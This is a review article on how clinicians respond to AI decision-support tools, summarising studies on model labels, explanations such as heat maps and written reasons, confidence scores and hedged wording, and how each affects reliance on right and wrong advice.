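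Clinicians had trouble using the area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of how well a model ranks patients who have a condition above those who do not. One objected that a model with an AUC of 0.88 could still strike the wrong balance for a particular clinical question. For example, if 100 of 1,000 patients have a condition, a model with that AUC might find 90 of them and raise 315 false alarms at one alarm threshold, or find 65 and raise 90 false alarms at a stricter one. The first threshold might suit a screening test and the second a decision about risky surgery, but the AUC is the same for both. Participants suggested giving false positives and false negatives instead, because doctors already know these terms. Clinicians also wanted to know when a result was good enough to act on.

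Both groups wanted explicit limits and warnings. The AI experts said that developers often fill in these sections too vaguely, partly because they lack the clinical background to judge which limits matter. The experts recommended writing them with clinicians. Along with the Google team's experience, this suggests that a vague limitation on the screen may reflect missing knowledge as much as poor design. Where knowledge is missing, someone has to investigate the limitation before better wording can help.

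Participants wanted the information inside the software and available at all times, with a short summary first and more detail on request. They liked the first page of the Model Facts label best but felt it lacked details about the training data. They also asked for presentations, e-learning and practice sessions. Wu and colleagues present on-screen information as an alternative to relying on training, whereas these participants wanted both.

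### Pop-ups, blocks and disclaimers

Participants in the interviews by Mingels and colleagues agreed less about how software should enforce its limits. AI experts thought it safest to restrict the inputs or block predictions for patients outside the tool's scope. Clinicians were divided, and some wanted to judge for themselves whether a patient was within scope. One argued that the decision should be left to the clinician because some people of 72 function better than their age suggests, while some in their 60s function much worse.

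That is a good argument against using age as a measure of fitness, but it doesn't show whether the tool works for a fit 72-year-old. If the developers trained and tested it only on people under 70, a clinician can't tell from knowing the patient how the tool will perform. If they set the limit at 70 out of caution and the tool works just as well above it, a block would withhold good advice. Clinicians could judge a block more fairly if the message included the reason for the limit.

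AI experts also suggested pop-ups to warn users who went outside the tool's scope. Clinicians were divided on these too. Some worried that users would tire of pop-ups and stop reading or heeding them. They also expected disclaimers to go unread or be forgotten by the time someone used the tool. Research on warnings supports that expectation, but the interviewers did not watch anyone use a tool with a disclaimer or a pop-up.

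The clinicians in the sample probably want to read more than most clinicians do. Mingels and colleagues invited 26 clinicians, and 18 declined, eight of them for lack of time. The remaining participants all worked in academic or specialised centres. Even they said that they or their colleagues would not have enough time to read up on a model, and one predicted that people would rarely look at references. Mingels and colleagues add that many of the participants seemed to lack an in-depth understanding of AI, which may have limited how well they could say what they needed.

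*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, a later analysis of the same 16 interviews, focuses more on differences between users. Mingels (2026) found that clinicians' needs depend on their role and clinical setting. Clinicians want guidance on how to act, while AI experts put more emphasis on technical characteristics and performance metrics. These findings suggest that no single information panel will suit everyone, but they do not independently confirm the first study because both used the same interviews.

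Mingels also found that clinicians learn about a tool by experimenting with it, which is a poor way to discover rare weaknesses. If a tool fails on a type of patient that makes up 2% of cases, a clinician who tries it on 20 patients has about a two-in-three chance of seeing none of them. Twenty good results could then make it harder for the clinician to believe a stated limitation.

### Explanations, summaries and human review

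Intensive care staff in Australia cared more about whether an alert was right than about how well the software explained it. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses about a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. The researchers showed participants alerts for which two explanation methods had produced different lists or rankings of factors. Participants were largely untroubled by the differences as long as the alert was accurate. One nurse said she would take an alert seriously even if its explanation was poor.

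Ignoring a poor explanation is safe only if the alert is right, as all the alerts in the study were. At the bedside, nobody yet knows whether an alert is right, and a strange explanation may be one of the few clues that it is wrong.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when clinicians first decide whether to trust a tool, and matter less as users gain expertise and become familiar with it. This would favour explanations that experienced users can hide. But the evidence for a change over time is weak, because the researchers interviewed each person once and no participant reported having used AI-driven decision support at work. Participants were predicting how they would feel about a tool after long use.

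When asked about design, seven of the 14 wanted short, optional explanations, and six wanted to see how certain a prediction was or whether it might be biased. Three suggested colour coding, such as traffic lights for the patient's level of deterioration, which would again be an output alert. Only two suggested limiting a tool's information to specific uses. One of them, a senior doctor, would trust the tool to list which patients to see first but not to choose a drug or a dose.

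For tools that summarise data, a link to the source may be more useful than a warning. In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 16 health professionals charts of a year's activity, sleep and blood pressure readings for invented patients at risk of heart disease. For half of the patients, the charts came with summaries written by a language model. Some participants began reading the summary first and using the charts to confirm it, and one said they might skip the raw data altogether if they could question a chatbot.

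Several participants worried about "blind trust" or about professionals becoming lazy. One suggested a label saying that AI had generated the text, and another wanted to click on a statement in the summary and see the chart it was based on. A label reminds users to check, and a link also makes checking quicker. One participant noticed that a summary had described a patient's blood pressure as a stage of hypertension when the readings did not meet the cut-off. The charts were on the same screen, which probably helped.

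Participants who trusted the summaries more were also more confident in the exercise plans they made for the patients (a correlation of 0.46). Pakianathan and colleagues take this as a sign that reliance rose with trust, but participants rated their own trust and confidence. Confidence was about the same with summaries (4.4 out of 5) as without them (4.3), and the researchers did not assess the quality of the plans.

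People at Geneva University Hospitals valued the ability to request human review of an automated decision more than any on-screen explanation. Bjelogrlic and colleagues ran six workshops there with 20 to 29 people at a time, including clinicians, software developers, patients and medical students. In a ranking exercise, 84% called human review essential, while 68% said the same of explanations of the determining factors, documentation of the training data and the model's confidence. Participants required more transparency from tools that intervened more deeply in care, from about 6.5 out of 10 for a public information tool to more than 7.7 for one that influences treatment. A 20-minute briefing on what explanation methods can and cannot do barely changed these scores.

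Participants in the ranking exercise were told to ignore feasibility, so they didn't have to consider that items on a real screen compete for space and attention. When participants later judged concrete proposals, they accepted 79 of 151 as they stood. Support for a right to contact a human weakened in the highest-stakes scenarios, because participants doubted that it was feasible. The ranking also can't show that a human reviewer who sees the tool's answer first may be misled by it too, as the radiologists in the mammography experiment were.

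### Behaviour when the tool is wrong

None of these studies measured how often clinicians followed wrong advice, and most gave them no known errors to catch.

| Study | Participants | What they responded to |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, evaluation | 4 clinicians | A prototype with invented patient data |
| Matthiesen and colleagues | 7 heart rhythm specialists | Five correct predictions |
| Mingels and colleagues | 8 clinicians, 8 AI experts | Three sample descriptions of a model |
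| Rahman and colleagues | 14 intensive care doctors and nurses | Correct alerts with differing explanations |
| Pakianathan and colleagues | 16 health professionals | Mostly accurate summaries of invented data |
| Bjelogrlic and colleagues | 20–29 people per workshop | Written scenarios and proposed safeguards |

Interviews are still the best way to learn some of what a designer needs to know. They showed that doctors find false positives easier to use than an AUC, and that one specialist thought a risk of "58.6%" was more precise than the evidence justified. They also revealed the danger that a Friday night message would go unread. This problem arises from staffing, so an experiment on a finished dashboard would probably have missed it.

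Interviews and co-design workshops are a weak guide to what people will do, because asking for information is different from using it under pressure. At the Geneva workshops, 25 of 29 people rated AI transparency as important or very important, although 13 had never come across the idea. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, many of the students followed false alarms despite the researchers' warning, although they might well have told an interviewer beforehand that they were determined to check.

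One of the Copenhagen specialists expected to read through everything for the first two months and to look only at the tool's output by the third, once he trusted it. When the developers tested the tool on past data, about one in three of its alarms was false. None of the five cases he saw included a false alarm, so the study could not show whether he would have caught one, even on the first day.

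## Experiments on explanations

Several research teams have deliberately given clinicians wrong advice, with and without an explanation, and counted how many followed it. In most of these experiments, explanations made clinicians more likely to follow correct advice but did little to help them reject wrong advice, although designers hope that a clinician who sees a bad reason will reject the advice based on it.

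### How tools produce explanations

A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but not what the model detected there. A bright patch over the left lung could mean that the model detected fluid, a tumour or a smudge. Skin-cancer tools usually use heat maps or other image-based explanations. The review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found them in 17 of 26 papers.

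A tool that works from patient records can list the factors that most influenced its output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to calculate a factor's weight. One is to remove the factor and see how much the output changes. Another, the Shapley method, averages the factor's contribution over every combination of the other factors.

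Suppose a tool estimates a 10% risk of sepsis without the patient's heart rate or age, 30% with heart rate alone, 20% with age alone and 50% with both. Removing heart rate lowers the full estimate by 30 points, and removing age lowers it by 20. The Shapley method gives heart rate 25 points (the average of 20 and 30) and age 15 (the average of 10 and 20). Both sets of weights correctly describe the same estimate, so two lists can differ without either being faulty, but neither helps the user judge whether 50% is right.

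Example-based explanations show past cases that resemble the current one. Often all of these cases have the diagnosis that the tool proposed. If the tool mistakes a harmless mole for melanoma, the user sees a row of melanomas that look like the mole. Language models can also give reasons in prose.

An explanation can affect users in at least three ways. It may persuade them to follow the tool more often whether it is right or wrong, which reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. It may expose an error, so that they reject wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice. Or it may teach them which kinds of case the tool gets wrong, which they can remember for later patients.

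An experiment in which all the advice is correct can't show whether explanations help users spot wrong advice or just persuade them to follow any advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all the advice in it was correct, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* also reports a benefit for correct advice.

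### Heat maps that revealed a biased model

In *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the most direct test of whether explanations expose errors. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states for an online survey of nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. Participants saw each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, then judged how likely the patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

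The first two cases came without AI advice and gave a baseline. The next six came with a model's estimates, from a standard model in three cases and a deliberately biased one in the other three. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw heat maps with these estimates. In the ninth case, the advice came from a hypothetical colleague.

One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reproduces one of its heat maps, which highlights the collarbones, ribs and spine instead of the lungs. Bone density can indicate a patient's age but not pneumonia. Another model diagnosed heart failure in overweight patients, and its heat map highlighted body fat, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care*.

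| Advice | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Biased advice lowered participants' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them. A clinician who understood the heat map and ignored the model would have stayed near 73%. The improvement of about two points could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the experiment doesn't prove that heat maps are useless. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than with no AI.

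There was also no sign that the heat maps persuaded participants, since accuracy was slightly higher with them for both kinds of advice. Biased advice did harm mostly by lowering specificity, meaning that participants more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have, and the heat maps did little to prevent this.

### Why a visible flaw went unused

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered the flaws obvious and expected participants to notice them. Participants may not have known how to read a heat map. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, and that only 31.6% had used clinical decision support before. Someone who doesn't know that a model can base its output on age has little reason to interpret a brightly coloured spine on the heat map as a sign that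 it did. The researchers also note that they tested the clinicians who make treatment decisions, and that others might have understood the explanations better.

Participants may also have reasonably blamed the odd colours on a crude heat map, since heat maps can look strange even when the model is working properly. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review, describes some types as noisy and sensitive to tiny changes in the image. Others highlight broad regions instead of precise structures. A user who has learned to overlook stray colour may also overlook it when it is caused by a fault in the model.

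A clinician who spots the flaw still can't conclude that the model's answer is wrong, because an 85-year-old may well have pneumonia. But the flaw means the model's estimate is worth little, so the clinician must diagnose the patient without help. On the cost-benefit account, many people would accept the estimate to avoid that effort. According to an editorial published with the study and quoted by AuntMinnie, time pressure in real practice would probably make such errors worse.

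The results can't show which of these reasons mattered most. A study could test the first reason by training half of its participants to read heat maps beforehand. If the trained participants still followed the biased models, the problem would be what people do after they see the flaw.

### Skin diagnosis by the public and by doctors

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared several forms of explanation in two experiments, one with 623 members of the public and one with 153 primary care physicians. The team came from Columbia, MIT, Stanford and other institutions, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

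Both experiments had the same four arms. Participants saw the AI's diagnosis with a confidence score only, with a heat map, with similar images that shared the proposed diagnosis, or with written reasons from a language model. Within each arm, some participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's answer first.

Members of the public judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on 10 and wrong on 2. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it, but accuracy fell on some images. The table gives the change in percentage points.

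| Shown with the diagnosis | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong, as would be expected if they worked by persuading people. Written reasons had the best overall result only because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong (13.4 × 10/12 − 21.1 × 2/12 ≈ 7.7 points). If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right half the time, written reasons would lower their accuracy by 3.9 points, and a confidence score alone would lower it by 3.0. Written reasons would beat the score alone only if the AI were right more than about 58% of the time.

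The differences in overall accuracy between the four arms could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, written reasons did more harm than a confidence score alone, and that difference was statistically significant.

The written reasons misled people partly because of how they were produced. One model made the diagnosis, and a separate language model, GPT-4V, then wrote reasons supporting it, even when it was wrong. In one case the diagnostic model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the text cited the mole's mismatched halves. The text rarely included invented features and mostly relied on ambiguous ones that a layperson could not assess. Xu and colleagues add that their instructions to the language model may have encouraged a confident tone, so more cautious wording might mislead fewer people.

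The physicians had a harder task, typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, drawn from 34 skin conditions. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Without it, the physicians' first choice was correct in 11.5% of cases, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with a confidence score alone and 17.7 with written reasons. Zewe reports in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with no explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.27).

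Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise made them resilient. The physicians' low baseline accuracy weakens this conclusion, because a physician who would have missed the diagnosis anyway loses no accuracy by following the AI to a different wrong answer. The clinicians in the Michigan study started at 73% accuracy, so wrong advice could lower it much more, which may be why they looked so much more vulnerable.

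The study's measure of deference has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if all their correct answers were on cases the AI also got right. Suppose a physician ignores the AI and has an 11.5% chance of being right on each case. If the AI is wrong on two cases, the physician will miss both about 78% of the time (0.885 × 0.885) and may be counted as deferential. This could also explain some of the link the researchers found between deference and poor unaided performance.

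A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that expertise protects people, because the students did the same task as the physicians. More of the students were deferential, although this could partly be because they knew less dermatology. Lead author Orson Xu suggests in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while novices may treat it as part of the evidence.

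One benefit of written reasons was that physicians' confidence tracked their accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows that a diagnosis is uncertain can refer the patient or order a biopsy. Among the public, however, written reasons weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong.

### Marks on an X-ray compared with example images

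In 2022, researchers at Johns Hopkins University compared a local explanation, which gives the reasons for one output, with a global one, which describes how the tool works in general. Their 220 participants were US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and most of them still in training. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong on two of them. The local explanation was a box drawn around the suspicious area. The global explanation was a typical X-ray of the proposed condition, with a note that the tool had found the patient's X-ray similar to it.

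When the AI's advice was right, physicians reached the correct diagnosis in 92.8% of readings with explanatory boxes and 85.3% with example images. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. This second difference could be due to chance, but each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice, so the study had little power to detect a real difference. The study also had no group without an explanation, so it shows which type worked better but not whether either improved on having none.

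The boxes saved physicians about four seconds per case. They also increased "reliance without verification", a measure combining speed and agreement, whether the advice was right or wrong. But physicians' confidence and their ratings of the advice's usefulness didn't differ significantly between the two types of explanation, so asking them which they preferred would probably have missed the effect on their behaviour.

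Radiologists on the research team drew the boxes by hand, so they were tidier than most automatic heat maps. A tidy box can make an error more convincing because it directs the physician's attention to one place. If the real problem is elsewhere, the physician may never see it.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Written explanations gave better results in an experiment with 101 US radiologists, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or more scans. A control group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

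Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures on wrong advice don't support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the advice with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain diagnosis.

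Some of the gain probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain answer. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy, but there was no significant effect among cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

When the model listed five diagnoses, radiologists adopted a wrong first entry in 63% of cases if its explanation was correct and in 80% if the explanation was also wrong. This was the most surprising result, because doctors are taught to consider alternatives so that they don't settle on one answer too soon, and the researchers thought a list might help in the same way. The model's mistakes fell on different cases in different formats, so the comparison with other formats is only rough. Still, radiologists may have taken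 the order of the list as a recommendation.

An explanation can be accurate even when the diagnosis is wrong, for instance if it correctly describes a shadow that the model then misinterprets. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that correct explanations of wrong advice misled participants into agreeing with it, while error-filled explanations of right advice lowered their performance. Explanations helped when they and the advice were both right or both wrong. If designers improve the explanations but not the diagnoses, more of the wrong diagnoses could come with correct explanations, the combination that misled participants.

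### The case for better explanations

Defenders of explanations reply that most experiments tested poor ones. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) argues that most methods produce explanations that are hard to interpret because they don't identify precise locations or use doctors' terms. Its system gives explanations that closely match those of clinicians. Compared with an ordinary AI, it increased clinicians' trust in the tool and confidence in their diagnoses, but the rise in accuracy was not significant.

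*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* describes a later experiment in which explanations brought a modest gain. The 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with AI advice alone and 82.7% when it came with explanations. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports a larger difference among radiologists who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those with explanations scored 83.8% and those without scored 79.1%.

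Both of these scores average accuracy on patients with and without disease. In the lung experiment, the two groups detected disease equally often (90.4%), which suggests that the explanations mainly helped radiologists avoid false alarms. If those false alarms were originally the AI's, the explanations would have helped radiologists notice its errors. Overall accuracy can't show whether this happened, because it also rises when users are persuaded to follow a mostly accurate tool, as the skin experiment showed.

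Other results count against the claim that quality is the main problem. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and heat maps, but the gain from adding heat maps was not significant. In the skin study, members of the public did better with written reasons than with heat maps or similar images, even when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor. This happened because the AI was right and the text persuaded people to follow it.

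Explanations can also be poor in different ways. Sun separates faithfulness (whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer) from plausibility (whether it seems coherent to people) and utility (whether it helps them reach their goal). The Michigan heat maps accurately showed what the biased models were using, so making them more faithful would not have helped. Clinicians might have done better with a sentence such as "This estimate is based mainly on bone density, not the lungs." The written reasons in the skin study had the opposite fault. They were easy to understand, but a second model wrote them after the diagnosis.

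Clinicians' trust is a poor test of an explanation's quality for the same reason. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, another review, found that explanations were linked to higher trust in four of seven medical imaging studies. A designer who chose the version clinicians trusted most could be choosing the most persuasive one.

### Explanations that users can check

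Defenders also argue that users can't catch an error if they can't check the explanation. The strongest support comes from outside medicine, in the maze experiments, where users could check a highlighted path at a glance.

Early trials of the fact-checking task in *Show me the evidence* had no time limit, and some participants focused so much on the source documents that they neglected the AI's decisions and explanations. The researchers then added a five-minute limit and changed the question so that participants would pay attention to the AI. In the main experiment, people who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents. The users who most need to check the AI's answers may therefore be the least likely to consult the documents.

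Clinicians in two of the medical experiments could also check the advice against evidence. Those in the Michigan study had laboratory results and symptoms, and the Johns Hopkins physicians could reopen the X-ray in a full viewer at any time. Many still followed wrong advice. Unlike opening a fact-checker's documents, rereading an X-ray means repeating most of the original task. The Copenhagen specialist spotted misleading defibrillator readings without repeating the diagnosis. Explanations may be better at exposing errors such as misleading readings than errors of interpretation.

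There is even less evidence on whether explanations teach users where a tool fails. Most participants saw only two to five wrong outputs, too few to learn a pattern from. When Xu and colleagues looked across all the images, they found that the AI tended to do better than people on subtle signs of disease, while people did better on atypical symptoms or when something unexpected appeared in the image. To test whether explanations can teach such a pattern, researchers could show users a long series of cases with explanations and feedback, then remove the explanations and check whether users still avoid relying on the tool when a case looks atypical. A designer could also state the pattern on the screen as a limitation, so that users don't have to learn it from cases.

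## Experiments on confidence scores and stated accuracy

Designers who can't explain why a tool reached an answer may still be able to tell users how often it is right. They can show a confidence score for each case, overall accuracy (such as "right in 80% of cases"), or similar-case accuracy (how often the tool was right on past cases like the current one). Tools built on language models can also hedge, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Unlike overall accuracy, which is the same for every case, the other formats could help clinicians decide when to stop following the tool, if the figure drops or the hedge appears when the tool is wrong.

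### Calibration and the confident mistake

A confidence score is well calibrated if about 90% of the outputs marked "90%" are right, about 60% of those marked "60%", and so on. The three imaginary tools below are each right in 800 of 1,000 cases.

| Tool | Confidence shown | Cases | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| A | 65% | 400 | 260 | 65% |
| B | 80% | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
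| C | 99% | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| C | 90% | 400 | 260 | 65% |

Tools A and B are calibrated, but B gives every case the same score, so its score is no more useful than an overall accuracy figure. Tool C is overconfident. Suppose a user is right in 75% of cases of every kind and believes the scores as stated. With tool A, they follow the outputs marked 90%, judge the rest alone and get 840 cases right. With B or C, they follow every output and get 800 right. A user who discovered that the outputs C marks 90% are right only 65% of the time could also reach 840, but only after seeing the outcomes of many cases.

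Tool A still makes 60 mistakes with a confidence score of 90%, and the high score gives users a reason to accept them. Good calibration keeps such mistakes rare but doesn't help users identify them.

Even a user who responds perfectly to tool A's scores will sometimes under-rely on it. If the user's errors are unrelated to the tool's, then in the 400 cases they judge alone, they avoid 105 of the tool's 140 mistakes but reject 65 of its 260 right answers. The errors are often related, because the same cases are hard for both. A user who got only 60% of those 400 cases right would do worse alone than by following the tool, which got 65% right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence information did not improve decisions because people also struggled with the cases on which the AI's confidence was low.

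### Guessing incomes with and without an accuracy figure

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang et al., 2026), drawing on an experiment with 272 people and five conditions, recommends that clinical tools show how accurate the AI was on similar earlier cases. It reports that this information improved decisions and was especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong, while stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions.

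In the original report, *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) describe recruiting US adults through Prolific, an online research panel. The participants were not physicians. In each round, they read a short table of facts about a Californian, such as age, education and weekly working hours, and guessed whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. They completed 10 practice rounds and then 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned after every guess whether they were right.

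The AI was right 80% of the time overall. To work out its accuracy on similar cases, the team trained a second model on the AI's mistakes and used it to sort people into groups. The screen showed the AI's accuracy within the relevant group next to the overall figure.

The table's last three columns give participants' odds of following the AI, relative to participants who saw only its answer. "High" and "low" mean that the confidence score or the similar-case accuracy was above or below 80%.

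| Participants saw | Correct guesses | AI right | AI wrong, figure low | AI wrong, figure high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| AI's answer only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Answer and confidence score | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Answer and similar-case accuracy | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Showing people the AI's overall accuracy made them follow it somewhat more often, as the decision rule predicts, but had little effect on their results. They scored 78% alone, so even following the AI every time would have gained them only two points. Stating an accuracy of 95% might help much more if the user is right 70% of the time.

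People shown the confidence score did at least as well as people shown similar-case accuracy, though the later article's title does not make this clear. Both groups scored significantly higher than people who had no AI. Their lead over people who saw only the AI's answer was smaller, and for the similar-case accuracy group it could easily be due to chance.

The claim about confident mistakes needs the most qualification. When the AI was wrong and the figure shown was high, both formats made people more likely to follow it than if they had seen no figure. The odds of following it were 2.8 times as high with the confidence score and 1.9 times as high with similar-case accuracy. If 75% of people follow such advice without a figure, these increases bring the share to 89% and 85%. The difference between the two formats was not statistically significant. The experiment also could not show whether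 similar-case accuracy exposes mistakes that the confidence score misses, because Behzad and colleagues picked cases in which the two figures were either both high or both low. A better test would use cases in which they disagree.

Similar-case accuracy would be harder to calculate in medicine. Someone has to decide which patients count as similar, and a narrow definition may leave only a few. If a tool was right on 8 of 10 similar patients, its true accuracy for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. A broader definition makes the estimate more stable but less specific to the patient being assessed.

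In the closest clinical experiment, reported in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), clinicians reading chest X-rays saw past images with the same label as the AI's diagnosis and had to judge whether the patient's image belonged with them. Their accuracy rose, particularly among radiologists who were unsure of their own answer. This supports giving clinicians similar cases to compare, but doesn't show how they would use a percentage.

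Feedback may also have mattered. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), citing controlled studies, reports that observed accuracy often influences people more than stated accuracy or confidence. The people guessing incomes had 50 rounds of immediate feedback to learn how reliable the figures were. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a shadow was cancer, and for many patients never finds out.

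Without such experience, people may not be persuaded by a good accuracy figure. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet they got only 49.8% of questions right after seeing its answers. Those who were surer of their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's. The phrasing of the figure may matter too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes a mock diagnosis task in which some students were told that the AI was 80% correct, some that it was 20% wrong, and some neither. According to the paper, warning people of errors made them less likely to pick up the AI's bias.

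### Confidence labels that fit and labels that mislead

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles to solve, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right on 10 puzzles and was labelled as high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles the label was accurate, with high confidence for right advice and low confidence for wrong advice. On seven it was misleading, with low confidence for right advice and high confidence for wrong advice. The other five were labelled "medium".

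People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with fitting confidence labels and by 2 points on those with misleading ones. Misleading labels made people more likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice and to keep a wrong answer despite right advice. The odds ratio for the first error, relative to keeping the right answer, was 0.14 with fitting labels and 0.46 with misleading ones. For the second error, relative to adopting the right advice, it rose from 0.54 to 6.29. A ratio above 1 means that people rejected right advice labelled "low confidence" more often than they took it.

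The 20-point gain is close to a best case, because when the labels fit, advice labelled as confident was never wrong. In practice, advice with a 90% confidence score would be wrong one time in ten even if the score were perfectly calibrated. Participants also saw the two sets of labels on different puzzles, in a fixed order, and never saw advice without a label. The experiment therefore shows that people act on labels, but it doesn't show how much better or worse they would do without them.

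Participants' usefulness ratings were a poor guide to label quality. On a four-point scale, they rated high-confidence advice 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. Whether the label fitted made much less difference to the ratings (2.21 against 2.09).

### Hedged wording

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, asked 404 people to answer medical questions with or without help from a fictional search engine built on a language model. When its responses expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but", participants had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. The improvement seemed to come from participants relying less on wrong responses, though some still followed them. Impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but") had weaker effects that could be due to chance.

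*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* summarises the evidence less favourably, reporting that hedging lowers acceptance without improving accuracy. Whether hedging improves accuracy depends on how many of the hedged answers are wrong.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% with "I'm completely sure it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the difference between "pretty" and "fairly" may be due to chance. But a phrase that leads people to reject almost every answer would be a poor way to introduce one that is right 60% of the time.

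A language model's hedges may be unrelated to its mistakes. *MRI-Eval* (2026) analysed 5,460 free-text answers by four language models to questions about MRI physics and scanners. Hedging separated wrong answers from right ones no better than chance (an AUC of about 0.50). *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models reported an average confidence of 94% however good their explanations were. It also describes a method of further training that improved the match between a model's hedges and its uncertainty. Until developers have checked that match for a clinical tool, its hedges are of little use and its confident tone is no evidence that an answer is right.

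### Confidence scores in pathology and radiology

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest clinical example of an unheeded confidence score. Eight pathologists diagnosed 115 biopsies from the larynx with and without AI, at least two weeks apart. The screen showed the AI's diagnosis, a confidence percentage, a "high" or "low" label and an optional heat map. With AI, they caught 88.8% of invasive cancers, compared with 82.7% without it.

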